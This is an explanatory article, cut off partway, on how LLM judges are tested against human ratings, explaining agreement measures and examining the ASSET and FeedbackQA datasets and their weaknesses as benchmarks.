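# ASSET, FeedbackQA, Summarize-from-Feedback and UltraFeedback as tests of LLM judges

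## What does it mean to test an LLM judge against human ratings?

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, prompted or trained to grade a text or choose the better of two. Researchers use LLM judges on summaries, answers and other writing that has no single correct form, mostly because human graders are slow and expensive. Researchers usually test a judge by running it on texts that people have already rated and measuring how closely its grades match the human ratings.

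ASSET (text simplification), FeedbackQA (question answering), Summarize-from-Feedback (summarisation) and UltraFeedback (instruction following) are public datasets that researchers use to test LLM judges. People rated the texts in the first three, but GPT-4 scored those in UltraFeedback, so a judge that matches UltraFeedback's scores agrees with another LLM judge rather than with people.

### Why people use LLM judges, and why they check them

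Automatic grading is older than LLM judges. BLEU and ROUGE, two metrics from the early 2000s, count the words and short phrases that a text shares with a reference text. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey of LLM judges, that these metrics do poorly on open-ended writing. An example from ASSET shows why. One crowd worker simplified "He settled in London, devoting himself chiefly to practical teaching" to "He lived in London. He was a teacher." Another good simplification could share very few words with this one. In the paper that introduced ASSET, Alva-Manchego, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared BLEU scores with people's ratings of 100 machine-made simplifications. The scores correlated fairly well with ratings of preserved meaning but only weakly with ratings of simplicity.

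People can do better, but not at the volume researchers now want. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studies how chatbots respond when users disagree with them. An expert labelled 320 responses by hand, and Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, labelled the full set.

LLM judges make mistakes that a careful person would not. Li and colleagues' survey describes judges that change their choice between two texts when the order of the texts is reversed. A common remedy is to ask twice, once in each order, and count conflicting answers as a tie. In *CARE* (ICML 2026), Zhao, Shin and colleagues gave a panel of small open models worthless answers, each just a stock opener such as "Thought process:", along with the correct answer for comparison. By majority vote, the panel marked 67% of the "Thought process:" answers as correct.

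A good result on one task also doesn't show that a judge will do well on another, so each new use of a judge needs its own check. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) covers 13 studies that report how often a judge agreed with medical experts, and the rates range from 66% to 96%.

### One test from start to finish

*Using LLM-as-a-judge for an automated and versatile evaluation*, Roucher's tutorial from Hugging Face (a company that hosts public models and datasets), works through a small test on FeedbackQA.

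The test starts with items, which are the things the judge grades. Here, each item is a question about Covid-19 and the answer that a search system returned. A rater is a person who gives ratings or preferences. Two raters have graded each item, each choosing one of four labels: excellent, acceptable, could be improved, or bad. Roucher converts these labels to 4, 3, 2 and 1.

A test also needs a target, the number or label it treats as the right answer for an item. Two raters often disagree, so someone has to decide how to turn their ratings into a single target. Roucher keeps only the items on which both raters gave the same label, uses that label as the target, and then draws seven items for each label, 28 in all.

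The judge then grades the same 28 items without seeing the targets. Roucher uses Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model from 2023, and asks it to rate from 0 to 10 how well each answer meets the user's concerns. Roucher measures the agreement between the judge's grades and the targets with Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and near 0 when there is none. The correlation is 0.567. Roucher then rewrites the prompt so that the model explains its reasoning before it grades and uses a four-point scale with a description for each point. On the same items, the correlation rises to 0.843.

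That is a large gain, but the sample has only 28 items. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.567 on a sample this small is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.78. Roucher also tested the new prompt on the same items that had exposed the old prompt's faults. The two raters correlate at only 0.563 across the whole training set, but this doesn't show that the judge outperforms people, because the judge was tested only on items where the raters agreed. The items on which they disagreed are probably the hardest.

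The choice of target can matter as much as the choice of judge. Zhao and colleagues also use FeedbackQA, but they keep the disputed items and average the two ratings. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* cites a more drastic case, in which the same grades from one judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

FeedbackQA contains pointwise ratings, in which a rater grades one text on its own. In a pairwise preference, the rater instead sees two texts for the same input and picks the better one. Preferences do not require raters to agree on what "acceptable" means, but they also do not show whether both texts were good or both were bad.

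Tests also differ in the aspect, or single quality, that raters grade, such as fluency, accuracy or helpfulness. A simplification that drops half of the original sentence may deserve a high rating for simplicity and a low one for preserving meaning. If the raters graded simplicity but the prompt asks the judge about overall quality, a mismatch between their ratings is weak evidence of the judge's skill or lack of it.

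### Four measures of agreement

Suppose people rated five answers from 1 to 5, and an LLM judge graded the same five. All the numbers here are invented.

| Answer | Target | Judge's grade | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

**Mean absolute error (MAE)** is the average distance between the judge's grade and the target, in points of the scale. With $n$ items, judge's grades $x_i$ and targets $y_i$,

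$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i - y_i|$$

The distances add up to 5, so the MAE is 5/5 = 1.0. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

**Pearson correlation** measures how well a straight line describes the relation between grades and targets. It works with deviations from the mean: $a_i$ is the judge's grade for item $i$ minus the judge's average grade, and $b_i$ is the target for that item minus the average target. Then

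$$r = \frac{\sum a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum b_i^2}}$$

The judge's mean is 4 and the targets' mean is 3. The products of the deviations add up to 6, and the squared deviations add up to 4 for the judge and 10 for the targets, so $r = 6/\sqrt{40} \approx 0.95$.

This judge's correlation with the human ratings is excellent, but its MAE is a full point on a five-point scale. The judge puts the answers in nearly the right order but rates them too generously, and correlation isn't affected by that generosity because it subtracts the means. It isn't affected by a change of scale either, as an example in Roucher's tutorial shows. The code there is supposed to convert the judge's 0–10 grades to the raters' 1–4 scale, but it divides by ten and adds one, so every grade lands between 1 and 2. The correlation is still 0.567, but the MAE would have been very high, since even a 10 becomes a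 2 where the raters gave a 4.

MAE can also mislead. A constant predictor, a baseline that gives every item the same grade without reading it, would have an MAE of 1.2 on the five answers if it graded each of them 3. That is not much worse than the judge's 1.0. The baseline's correlation is undefined because the formula divides by zero when the grades never vary.

**Accuracy** suits labels and preferences. It is the share of items on which the judge's choice equals the target:

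$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of matching items}}{n}$$

Suppose people and an LLM judge each compare summaries A and B in five pairs. People prefer A, A, A, B, B and the judge chooses A, A, B, B, B. The judge agrees with people on four of the five pairs, so its accuracy is 0.80.

**Cohen's kappa** corrects accuracy for the matches that would happen by luck. With $P_o$ for the observed agreement and $P_e$ for the agreement to expect by chance,

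$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

In the example, people chose A 60% of the time and the judge chose it 40% of the time. If they chose independently at those rates, both would choose A on 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of pairs and both would choose B on 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%. The agreement expected by chance, $P_e$, is therefore 0.48, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.48)/(1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.62. Suppose instead that people preferred A in 80% of pairs and the judge always chose A, regardless of the summaries. Its accuracy would again be 0.80, but $P_e$ would also be 0.80, so kappa would be 0.

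Labels are often lopsided in practice. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tests LLM judges on chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis. The researchers chose kappa because they expected most of the judges' verdicts to be negative. Their three judges had kappas between 0.56 and 0.75 against the human consensus. For ordered scales, researchers can also use weighted kappa. Its quadratic form penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a 5 against a 1 counts sixteen times as much as a 5 against a 4.

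None of these measures explains why a judge disagrees with human raters. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compares Pearson correlation with kappa for several judges and finds that the two show broadly similar patterns and give little insight into the causes of disagreement.

### How much agreement is enough?

A kappa of 0.6 is hard to interpret alone because people do not agree perfectly with each other. The natural comparison is inter-rater agreement, which is how closely two or more raters match on the same items. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI models, the judge matched human annotators on 86.7% of comparisons (kappa 0.71), while the annotators matched each other on 88.9% (kappa 0.76). This suggests that the judge agrees with a person nearly as often as a second person would.

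*Judge's Verdict* (2025) counts an LLM judge as human-like if its average kappa with human raters is within one standard deviation of the average between two human raters, which was 0.801. The models that passed scored from 0.781 to 0.816.

Agreement between human raters can be a loose standard for a judge. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts labelled the same material as the judge. On one of three questions, whether a model had merely recalled a law from memory, the judge's kappa was 0.77, within the range of 0.62 to 0.88 for pairs of experts. A judge with a kappa of only 0.62 would also have been within that range.

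Low agreement among people is even harder to interpret. On the least reliable label in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, judge and expert reached a kappa of 0.52, and two experts reached 0.54. The researchers conclude that much of the difficulty lies in the label itself, which seems right. But the same kappa can come from different kinds of error. Two people who disagree may err in different directions, so their errors partly cancel when a researcher averages over many items, whereas a judge that consistently prefers long answers, for example, errs in the same direction every time.

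### The four datasets

Each dataset has a paper that describes how its makers collected the ratings. Alva-Manchego and colleagues built ASSET, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ASSET* gives the size of its ratings file. Li, Sharma and colleagues (2022) presented FeedbackQA in *Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability*. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) released Summarize-from-Feedback with *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, as part of OpenAI's work on training models to match human preferences. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built UltraFeedback as training data for open models and described it in *ULTRAFEEDBACK*.

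| Dataset | Task | Who rated | Scale | Number of ratings | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | Simplifying sentences from Wikipedia | Crowd workers | 0–100 on three aspects | 4,500 | 2020 |
| FeedbackQA | Answering questions about Covid-19 | Crowd workers | Four worded labels | 9,434 feedback samples | 2022 |
| Summarize-from-Feedback | Summarising Reddit posts and news articles | Hired labelers | Pairwise preference; also 1–7 on four aspects | 64,832 preferences, plus the 1–7 ratings | 2020 |
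| UltraFeedback | Following instructions of many kinds | GPT-4, no people | 1–5 on four aspects | About 1.02 million (four for each of 255,864 answers) | 2023 |

The makers of FeedbackQA, Summarize-from-Feedback and UltraFeedback wanted feedback on which to train models, while the makers of ASSET collected their ratings to check metrics such as BLEU. None of the four datasets began as an exam for LLM judges. They ended up together because they are free to download, carry numerical ratings or labels that convert to numbers, and differ in task and scale. A researcher with a new judge method can run it on all of them and claim some breadth. (A judge method is any procedure that turns the output of one or more LLM judges into a final grade, whether by prompting, calibration or aggregation.)

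CARE combines the grades of many LLM judges whose errors resemble each other, for instance because they all favour long answers. Zhao and colleagues compare its MAE on six datasets with that of simpler methods, such as averaging, and report that CARE's is the lowest on all six. Four of the six datasets are those in the table, and only in these does the judge grade a short text that a person or system produced in response to a given input. In Review-5K, the judge grades research papers submitted to a conference. In Yelp, it guesses how many stars a customer gave a business, which reflects the customer's opinion of the business rather than the quality of the review.

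Cui and colleagues obtained UltraFeedback's scores from GPT-4, and their comparison of datasets lists its annotator as "AI". Zhao and colleagues mistakenly describe the scores as a combination of GPT-4's and human raters'. Cost alone would have made human raters unlikely. Li, Sharma and colleagues paid crowd workers 40 cents for each rating with a written explanation, and a million ratings at that price would have cost about 400,000 dollars.

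## What does ASSET measure, and where is it weak?

ASSET consists of two collections, and only the smaller one can test an LLM judge. The larger has 23,590 simplifications that crowd workers wrote, ten for each of 2,359 sentences from English Wikipedia. Metrics such as BLEU use these as reference texts. The smaller collection has 4,500 ratings of 100 simplifications written by computer programs. Hugging Face distributes the two as separate configurations and loads the human-written simplifications by default, so anyone testing a judge has to select the ratings configuration by name.

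### The human-written simplifications

ASSET's 2,359 original sentences come from an August 2009 version of Wikipedia. They were taken from TurkCorpus, an earlier dataset in which workers mostly swapped difficult words for easier ones. For ASSET, workers could also split a sentence, reorder it or delete whatever seemed unimportant. In the 359-sentence test set, 31.2% of ASSET's simplifications are less than three quarters as long as the original, compared with 9.9% of TurkCorpus's.

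Alva-Manchego and colleagues took one simplification from ASSET and one from TurkCorpus for each of the 359 test sentences and asked workers to compare them. Workers found ASSET's version easier to read in 41.2% of cases and TurkCorpus's in 20.1%, and called the rest similar. But they more often chose TurkCorpus's version as better at preserving meaning, by 37.9% to 23.7%. Deleting material tends to make a sentence easier to read but less complete. The workers' pairwise preferences could also be used to test a judge, but Hugging Face's version of ASSET leaves them out.

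### How people rated 100 simplifications

For the ratings, Alva-Manchego and colleagues picked 100 original sentences at random and took one program's output for each. Their paper names five programs. PBSMT-R and SBSMT-SARI are statistical systems that translate difficult English into easier English. Hybrid combines that approach with an analysis of the sentence's meaning. NTS-SARI and ACCESS are neural networks from 2017 and 2020. The released file also has outputs from a sixth program, DMASS-DCSS.

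The researchers selected outputs so that the mix of splitting, shortening and paraphrasing would match that of ASSET's human-written simplifications. This gave them a varied sample, but probably also more damaged sentences than a random draw would have, because people rewrite freely and these programs often made mistakes when they did the same.

Each worker saw the original and the simplification together and marked agreement with three statements, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree):

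- Meaning: the simplified sentence "adequately expresses the meaning of the Original", though it may omit the least important information.
- Fluency: "The Simplified sentence is fluent, there are no grammatical errors."
- Simplicity: "The Simplified sentence is easier to understand than the Original sentence."

The simplicity statement compares the output with the original. A judge prompted to read only the output and grade how simple it is would therefore measure something different. For example, if a program copies a short, plain original word for word, the output is simple but no easier to understand than the original. A rater who takes the statement literally would give the copy 0, while another might use 50 to mean "no change".

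Before rating, workers had to pass a qualification test of six sentence pairs. Three were simplifications by other workers, chosen so that one split the sentence, one shortened it and one contained grammar and spelling mistakes. A good rater should mark each of these up or down on the right aspect. Another pair appeared twice, to check whether the worker rated it consistently. The last pair contained two unrelated sentences, to catch workers who weren't reading. The researchers reviewed all the answers by hand. Workers also had to live in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and have more than 1,000 approved tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk and an approval rate of at least 95%.

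Fifteen workers rated each of 100 simplifications on three aspects, which gives 4,500 rows, each holding one worker's rating of one simplification on one aspect. Averaging the fifteen ratings leaves 300 targets, 100 for each aspect. A researcher can also treat every row as a separate target, as Zhao and colleagues appear to do when they use ASSET's human rating field as the target.

### How closely do the raters agree?

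Alva-Manchego and colleagues report a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.687 for fluency, 0.686 for meaning and 0.628 for simplicity, and call this moderate agreement. Each step of the calculation affects what these numbers mean.

They normalised each rating by subtracting the worker's average and dividing by the worker's standard deviation, then sorted the results into five bins of equal width. For each of the 100 simplifications, they picked one worker's bin as "annotator A" and used the rounded average of the other workers' ratings as "annotator B". They computed kappa between A and B over the whole set, then repeated the draw 1,000 times and averaged the kappas.

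Normalising removes any difference in how strict the workers are. Suppose one worker rates three simplifications 90, 80 and 70, and another rates the same three 60, 40 and 20 (invented numbers). After normalisation both have ratings of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so they agree perfectly, but their raw ratings are 40 points apart on average. Researchers download the raw file, and a judge scored by mean absolute error against single raw ratings will have some error from that gap whatever scores it gives. The bins also hide smaller differences, since two ratings in the same bin count as identical.

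Comparing one worker with the average of fourteen also gives a higher figure than comparing two workers. An average is steadier than a single rating because individual errors partly cancel. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two single raters, and their errors are independent and about equally large, the correlation between one rater and the average of $k$ others is

$$r_k = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}}}$$

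With $k = 14$, an $r_k$ of 0.628 corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.43, and 0.687 to about 0.50. The conversion is rough because it treats kappa as a correlation, but it suggests that two individual raters in ASSET agree a good deal less than the published figures imply.

Alva-Manchego, Scarton and Specia (2021) published both kinds of figure for a later dataset, so it can be used to check this reasoning. For *The (Un)Suitability of Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Text Simplification*, they collected ratings in nearly the same way, again with fifteen workers for each simplification. One worker's simplicity ratings had a rank correlation of 0.607 with the average of the rest. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the texts, was 0.386. The formula above converts 0.607 to 0.41, which is close to the published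 ICC. Using the usual verbal scales, the researchers described the same ratings as showing a "large" correlation but only "fair" agreement.

### What do the ratings follow?

Alva-Manchego and colleagues compared the average ratings with BLEU and SARI. SARI compares an output with both the original and the human-written versions, and scores the words that the program added, kept and deleted. They also measured simple features of the text, such as its length. The table gives Pearson correlations over the 100 simplifications, with ASSET's human-written versions as references for BLEU and SARI.

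| Metric or feature | Fluency | Meaning | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| SARI | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Length relative to the original | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Edit distance from the original | −0.40 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Share of words deleted | −0.43 | −0.67 | −0.19 |
| Share of words reordered | −0.37 | −0.57 | −0.18 |
| Number of sentence splits | −0.13 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
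| Rarity of words relative to the original | 0.04 | 0.08 | −0.05 |

Edit distance counts the characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into the other. Its correlation of −0.67 with the meaning ratings is the most useful number here for testing a judge. People rated meaning as less well preserved when a program changed more of the sentence, so a few lines of code can predict those ratings fairly well. A judge that reaches 0.65 on meaning might only be measuring how much the text changed. Anyone who reports a judge's correlation on this aspect should also report the correlation for edit distance.

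Simplicity ratings are harder to explain. None of the text features has a statistically significant correlation with them, and the strongest correlation is −0.19. Even word rarity and sentence length, which are supposed to affect how hard a text is, don't explain which simplifications people found easier. SARI, which was designed to measure gains in simplicity, has a correlation of only 0.28. Alva-Manchego and colleagues point out that people in SARI's original test counted good word replacements, which is a narrower task than judging whether a sentence is easier to understand.

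One likely explanation is that many of the outputs were broken. A garbled sentence is not easier to understand than the original, even if its words are short, so simplicity ratings would partly measure whether the program had produced readable English. Later work on the 2021 dataset, which has much the same programs and the same simplicity statement, supports this. *REFeREE* (2024) reports that the three aspects correlate strongly there. *Simplicity Level Estimate (SLE)* (2023), which introduces a metric for simplicity alone, keeps only the outputs that people rated well above average on both fluency and meaning, about 30% of them. Low simplicity ratings on the rest may just reflect bad grammar or lost content. ASSET has 100 outputs, so a comparable filter would leave about 30.

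A simplification can also score well on simplicity while losing part of the meaning. In an example from the 2021 dataset, the original reads "In 1998, Culver ran for Iowa Secretary of State and was victorious." The program dropped the last three words, which removed the fact that Culver won. Raters still put its simplicity about half a standard deviation above their average, and they were right to, given the question. A judge that lowered its simplicity grade because of the missing victory would disagree with them for a sensible reason.

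### Old programs, and raters who are not the readers

An obvious weakness is the set's small size. Fifteen ratings per text make each average fairly steady, but with only 100 texts, a judge's correlation with these averages has a wide margin of error.

The age of the programs is probably a more serious weakness. In *LENS* (Maddela, Dou and colleagues, 2022), trained student annotators rated the overall quality of many simplification systems on 100 sentences from the set that TurkCorpus and ASSET share. One "system" returned the original sentences unchanged, and its average rating was 76.8 out of 100. Four of the five programs named in ASSET's paper were also rated, and all four scored lower than the unchanged originals: SBSMT-SARI averaged 73.7, ACCESS 73.3, PBSMT-R 72.4 and Hybrid 55.4. Human-written simplifications from ASSET averaged about 86.

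Liu, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings*, give an example of such output. A program turned the sentence "For example, the stylebook of the Associated Press is updated annually" into ", the stylebook is updated." Any current language model can tell that this is bad. A judge can earn a respectable correlation on ASSET by separating broken sentences from intact ones, but that ability is of little use for grading the fluent simplifications that language models write now.

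The raters also don't represent the intended readers. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (McMillan-Major, Osei et al., 2021) describes ASSET's goal as making sentences easier for non-native speakers of English. The raters were experienced online workers in three mostly English-speaking countries, and the paper gives no information about their first language, education or reading ability. Fluent readers may find "devoting himself chiefly to" no harder than "mainly doing". They can guess what a learner would struggle with, but they rate only whether the sentence is easier, with no reader specified. A judge that matches these ratings therefore matches fluent adults' opinions about simplicity. Finding out whether learners understand the text better would take something like a comprehension test.

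The raters also saw each sentence alone. The meaning statement allows a simplification to omit "the least important information", but importance depends on the surrounding paragraph. A date may matter in one article and not in another. People who write simplifications also make mistakes without context. One original in the shared set describes a novel about a successful neurosurgeon and begins "His next work, Saturday, follows an especially eventful day". A TurkCorpus worker turned this into "His next work at Saturday will be a successful Neurosurgeon." Someone who had read the previous sentence would probably have known that *Saturday* was a book.

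The sentences are also short, averaging about 20 words and punctuation marks, and McMillan-Major and colleagues note that they cover only a small part of Wikipedia's topics. Researchers still use the ratings. *VoirDire* (2026), which proposes a way to combine the grades of several LLM judges, includes ASSET among its six test sets with numerical scores.

### Later sets of human ratings

Several groups have since collected larger or newer ratings of simplifications. Simplicity-DA, the 2021 dataset discussed above, has 600 outputs, 100 from each of six programs. ASSET also includes outputs from five of these programs, so Simplicity-DA fixes the problem of ASSET's small size but not of its age. *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification* (2025) still uses Simplicity-DA, comparing readability formulas with its ratings.

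Simplicity-DA is large enough that Alva-Manchego, Scarton and Specia could split its outputs into halves with lower and higher simplicity ratings and compute each metric's correlation with the ratings within each half. BLEU's correlation was 0.405 in the lower half and 0.235 in the upper. The best metric over all the data was a version of BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their words' meanings as a neural network represents them, and its correlation fell from 0.512 to 0.287. Some of the drop may be arithmetic, since correlations shrink when the ratings within a group lie closer together. But the researchers plausibly conclude that a low score from these metrics is a fair sign of a bad simplification, while a high score is only weak evidence of a good one. A researcher could run the same split on an LLM judge, and the upper half would be more informative.

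*Rethinking Automatic Evaluation in Sentence Simplification* (2021) instead collected 9,000 ratings of human-written simplifications on a five-point scale. This set, Human-Likert, contains far less broken English. *REFeREE* found that most metrics performed inconsistently between Human-Likert and Simplicity-DA, so success on one is weak evidence of success on the other. The 2021 paper also describes ASSET's ratings as 30 per aspect on a Likert scale, but the released file has 15 per aspect on a scale from 0 to 100. *A New Dataset and Empirical Study for Sentence Simplification in Chinese* (2023) reuses ASSET's three aspects, with three workers rating 100 human-written simplifications.

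Maddela and colleagues' dataset, SimpEval, has two parts. The older part covers the 24 systems in the comparison above. The newer part uses 60 long sentences that editors added to Wikipedia in October and November 2022, chosen partly so that they would not be in language models' training data. Two people, two older neural systems and GPT-3.5 simplified each sentence, GPT-3.5 twice with different prompts, which gives 360 simplifications.

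| Ratings | Texts | Ratings per text | Scale | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 100 program outputs | 15 on each of three aspects | 0–100 | Kappa 0.63 to 0.69 |
| Simplicity-DA | 600 program outputs | 15 on each of three aspects | 0–100 | ICC 0.386 (simplicity) |
| SimpEval, older part | 2,400, mostly program outputs | 5, overall quality | 0–100 | Alpha 0.70 |
| SimpEval, newer part | 360 from people and models | 3, overall quality | 0–100 | Alpha 0.32 |

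Alpha here is Krippendorff's alpha, another coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. It fell from 0.70 in the older part of SimpEval to 0.32 in the newer part, although the researchers used the same rating method for both. They attribute the drop partly to GPT-3.5, which averaged 79.6 with its better prompt, against about 82 for the two people. When all the texts are decent, raters have few clear differences in quality to agree on. The older part included sentences with their words scrambled, which are easy to rate low. The newer sentences were also about twice as long, so the quality of the texts may not fully explain the drop.

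This casts doubt on ASSET's agreement figures as well. Its kappas of 0.63 to 0.69 look better than any agreement figure in the newer part of SimpEval, but ASSET's raters may have agreed because some of the outputs were obviously bad. They might agree much less about two fluent simplifications from current models.

Maddela and colleagues also had the newer simplifications rated by ASSET's method, with a separate 0–100 rating for each aspect. The systems' average fluency ratings all fell between 88 and 94, while their average simplicity ratings ranged from 58 to 84. T5-3B, one of the older neural systems, had both the highest fluency and the lowest simplicity. By 2022, fluency ratings had almost stopped distinguishing between systems, and they make up a third of ASSET's ratings.

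### How well do LLM judges grade simplifications?

Liu and colleagues tested seven LLM judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on simplifications written by language models. They first checked how well human raters agree in existing datasets. In Newsela-Likert, which contains rated simplifications of news sentences, the intraclass correlation (ICC) between raters was 0.213 for meaning and only 0.054 for simplicity. In the newer part of SimpEval, it was 0.228. They concluded that such ratings are a poor standard and built a new test.

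The new test, SynthSimpliEval, has 260 difficult sentences, each simplified by four Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The researchers assumed that larger models write better simplifications, so they checked whether the judges' scores rose with model size, not whether they matched human ratings. The scores did rise with size for single judges, and more strongly for the average of all seven. Four existing metrics showed no strong relation to size, and two of them tended to give larger models lower scores.

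Human ratings give some support to the assumption about size. Three specialists in language technology rated 80 of the simplifications, drawn from 20 sentences, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.759 with model size. They also agreed well with each other (ICC 0.671). Liu and colleagues attribute this agreement to clear instructions and better sentences, but the specialists' shared training and the large gap between a 1-billion and a 70-billion model may also have helped. The sample is also small. Size is a reasonable stand-in for average quality, but it can't show that a judge grades any particular sentence as a person would.

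The LLM judges agreed with one another on Newsela-Likert, with ICCs around 0.65, where people had almost no agreement about simplicity. The judges may have been more careful than the human raters, or they may share the same preferences. The figures are consistent with either explanation. On the newer part of SimpEval, the judges' ICC was only 0.32. They too seem to have trouble ranking simplifications that are all fairly good.

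The best evidence directly comparing LLM judges with people comes from German texts. *DETECT* (2025), which introduces a metric for German simplification, compares the average grades of three LLM judges with those of three human graders. The correlation was 0.77 for meaning, 0.45 for fluency and 0.28 for simplicity. People gave one cluster of texts total scores below 20, while the judges gave the same texts scores from 40 to 100. *German4All* (2025) also reports significant correlations between an LLM judge and human annotations, for example between the judge's verdicts on added information and people's marks for invented content.

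In *DETECT*, as with BLEU on ASSET, meaning is the easiest aspect to predict and simplicity the hardest, so merging the aspects into one score is risky. The judges' total scores in *DETECT* had a correlation of 0.72 with people's, but their simplicity scores had a correlation of only 0.28, even though the task is simplification. Liu and colleagues recommend a single overall grade because their judges agreed with each other more on it than on meaning or simplicity alone, but the difference is tiny (0.657 against 0.650 and 0.640 on Newsela-Likert).

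A judge's prompt also affects its scores. With one worked example in the prompt, one of Liu and colleagues' judges gave a large share of the simplifications 4 out of 5, and its scores had a correlation of 0.335 with model size. With several examples, the judge became stricter and the correlation rose to 0.626. *AutoMetrics* (2025), which tests judges on SimpEval, bases its prompt on the instructions given to the human raters. The prompt defines five points on the 0–100 scale; for example, 100 means fully simplified, entirely fluent and faithful to the original. Combining these three qualities in one prompt suits SimpEval because its raters gave one overall grade. On ASSET, the equivalent would be three prompts, one for each statement the workers saw.

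## What does FeedbackQA measure, and where is it weak?

FeedbackQA's ratings record how well crowd workers thought a passage from a health agency or government website answered a question about Covid-19. Li, Sharma and colleagues (2022) collected them as training data for *Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability of Question Answering*, to find out whether users' reactions could improve a search system that was already running and whether a model could learn from them to explain why an answer was good or bad. A model trained on thousands of ratings can average out many of the raters' errors, but when the ratings are used to test an LLM judge, those errors lower the judge's score however many items there are.

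### How the ratings came about

Li and colleagues first built the search system. They copied pages about Covid-19 from the websites of the World Health Organization (WHO) and of public bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Quebec. Where a page listed frequently asked questions, they kept the questions and answers unchanged. From other pages they took passages and paid crowd workers 20 cents per question to write questions about them. The workers were supposed to ask what a member of the public would ask, without copying from the passage or being too general. This gave 27,722 questions and 2,951 passages.

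For each source, the researchers then trained a retriever, a program that finds an existing text instead of writing a new one. The retriever used BERT, a neural network from 2018, to turn questions and passages into lists of numbers, and ranked the passages by how similar their numbers were to the question's. The researchers trained it to rank the passage that belonged to a question above the others.

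In the second stage, each worker saw a question with the retriever's top two passages, labelled each passage "excellent", "acceptable", "could be improved" or "bad", and explained its strengths or weaknesses in writing. The questions were again based on particular passages, because a worker could hardly think of enough questions to cover several hundred passages. To qualify, workers had to match the researchers' labels on a set of test pairs.

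Li and colleagues collected 9,434 feedback samples on four of the five sources. They left out the fifth, Quebec, to see whether feedback on the other four would help there too. The last column of the table gives the share of test questions for which the retriever ranked the right passage first.

| Source | Passages | Feedback samples | Right passage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 956 | 3,668 | 48.5% |
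| United States | 598 | 2,628 | 65.3% |
| Australia | 584 | 2,264 | 47.3% |
| WHO | 226 | 874 | 81.2% |
| Quebec | 587 | None | 81.5% |

Each question has one passage marked as its answer, but workers rated two passages per question, so at least half of the passages they rated were not the marked one. Some of these may still have answered the question, but others were about something else. For the question "Can students work in aged care?", for example, the retriever returned a passage about how care homes should protect their residents.

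The ratings contain useful information about such mistakes. Li and colleagues trained a second model to predict the ratings and used its predictions to reorder the retriever's top five passages. Where workers had disagreed about a passage, the model learned to predict the share who chose each label rather than a single label. Reordering raised the share of questions with the right passage first from 64.8% to 66.6%. A model trained on the much larger set of questions and passages reached 66.0%, and one trained on both reached 68.0%. Feedback also raised accuracy on Quebec's pages, which nobody had rated, from 81.5% to 83.7%, but lowered it on the WHO's from 81.2% to 77.1%. These effects are modest, but random labels would not have produced the overall gain.

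### Two raters or three?

Li and colleagues report that three different workers rated each question-passage pair, and they kept that number in the version published in May 2022. But people who use the public release describe two. Roucher's tutorial mentions two ratings per pair, and Zhao and colleagues use the average of two ratings as their target. McGill-NLP, the university group that released the data, writes only "multiple feedback" in its *Dataset Card for FeedbackQA*.

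The loading script in McGill-NLP's *FeedbackQA* repository doesn't specify how many ratings each pair has either, because it stores them as a list of any length. Roucher's code reads only the first two entries, so it would silently drop a third rating. Anyone who uses the file should count the entries before describing the target.

The number of pairs also depends on how many raters each one had. If each of the 9,434 feedback samples is one worker's rating, the samples cover about 3,100 pairs at three raters each, or about 4,700 at two. Zhao and colleagues use the validation set, which holds a tenth of the data and so would have about 300 to 500 pairs.

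A third human rating would be useful because combining the two ratings into a target leaves no human rating to compare with the judge's. With three, a researcher could combine two into the target and use the third to measure how well a human does at the same task.

The second-best label also has two names. Li and colleagues call it "good" when they describe their method but "acceptable" in their examples, and the conversion table in Roucher's code also uses "acceptable". It is unclear which word the workers saw, and people may well call a passage acceptable that they would not call good.

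### Would another rater choose the same label?

Roucher found a correlation of 0.563 between the two raters, and this estimate is fairly precise. Even if the training set had only 2,200 pairs (70% of the data, with three raters each), the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.53 to 0.59. The raters agreed only moderately, even though the qualification test had already removed workers whose labels differed too much from the researchers'.

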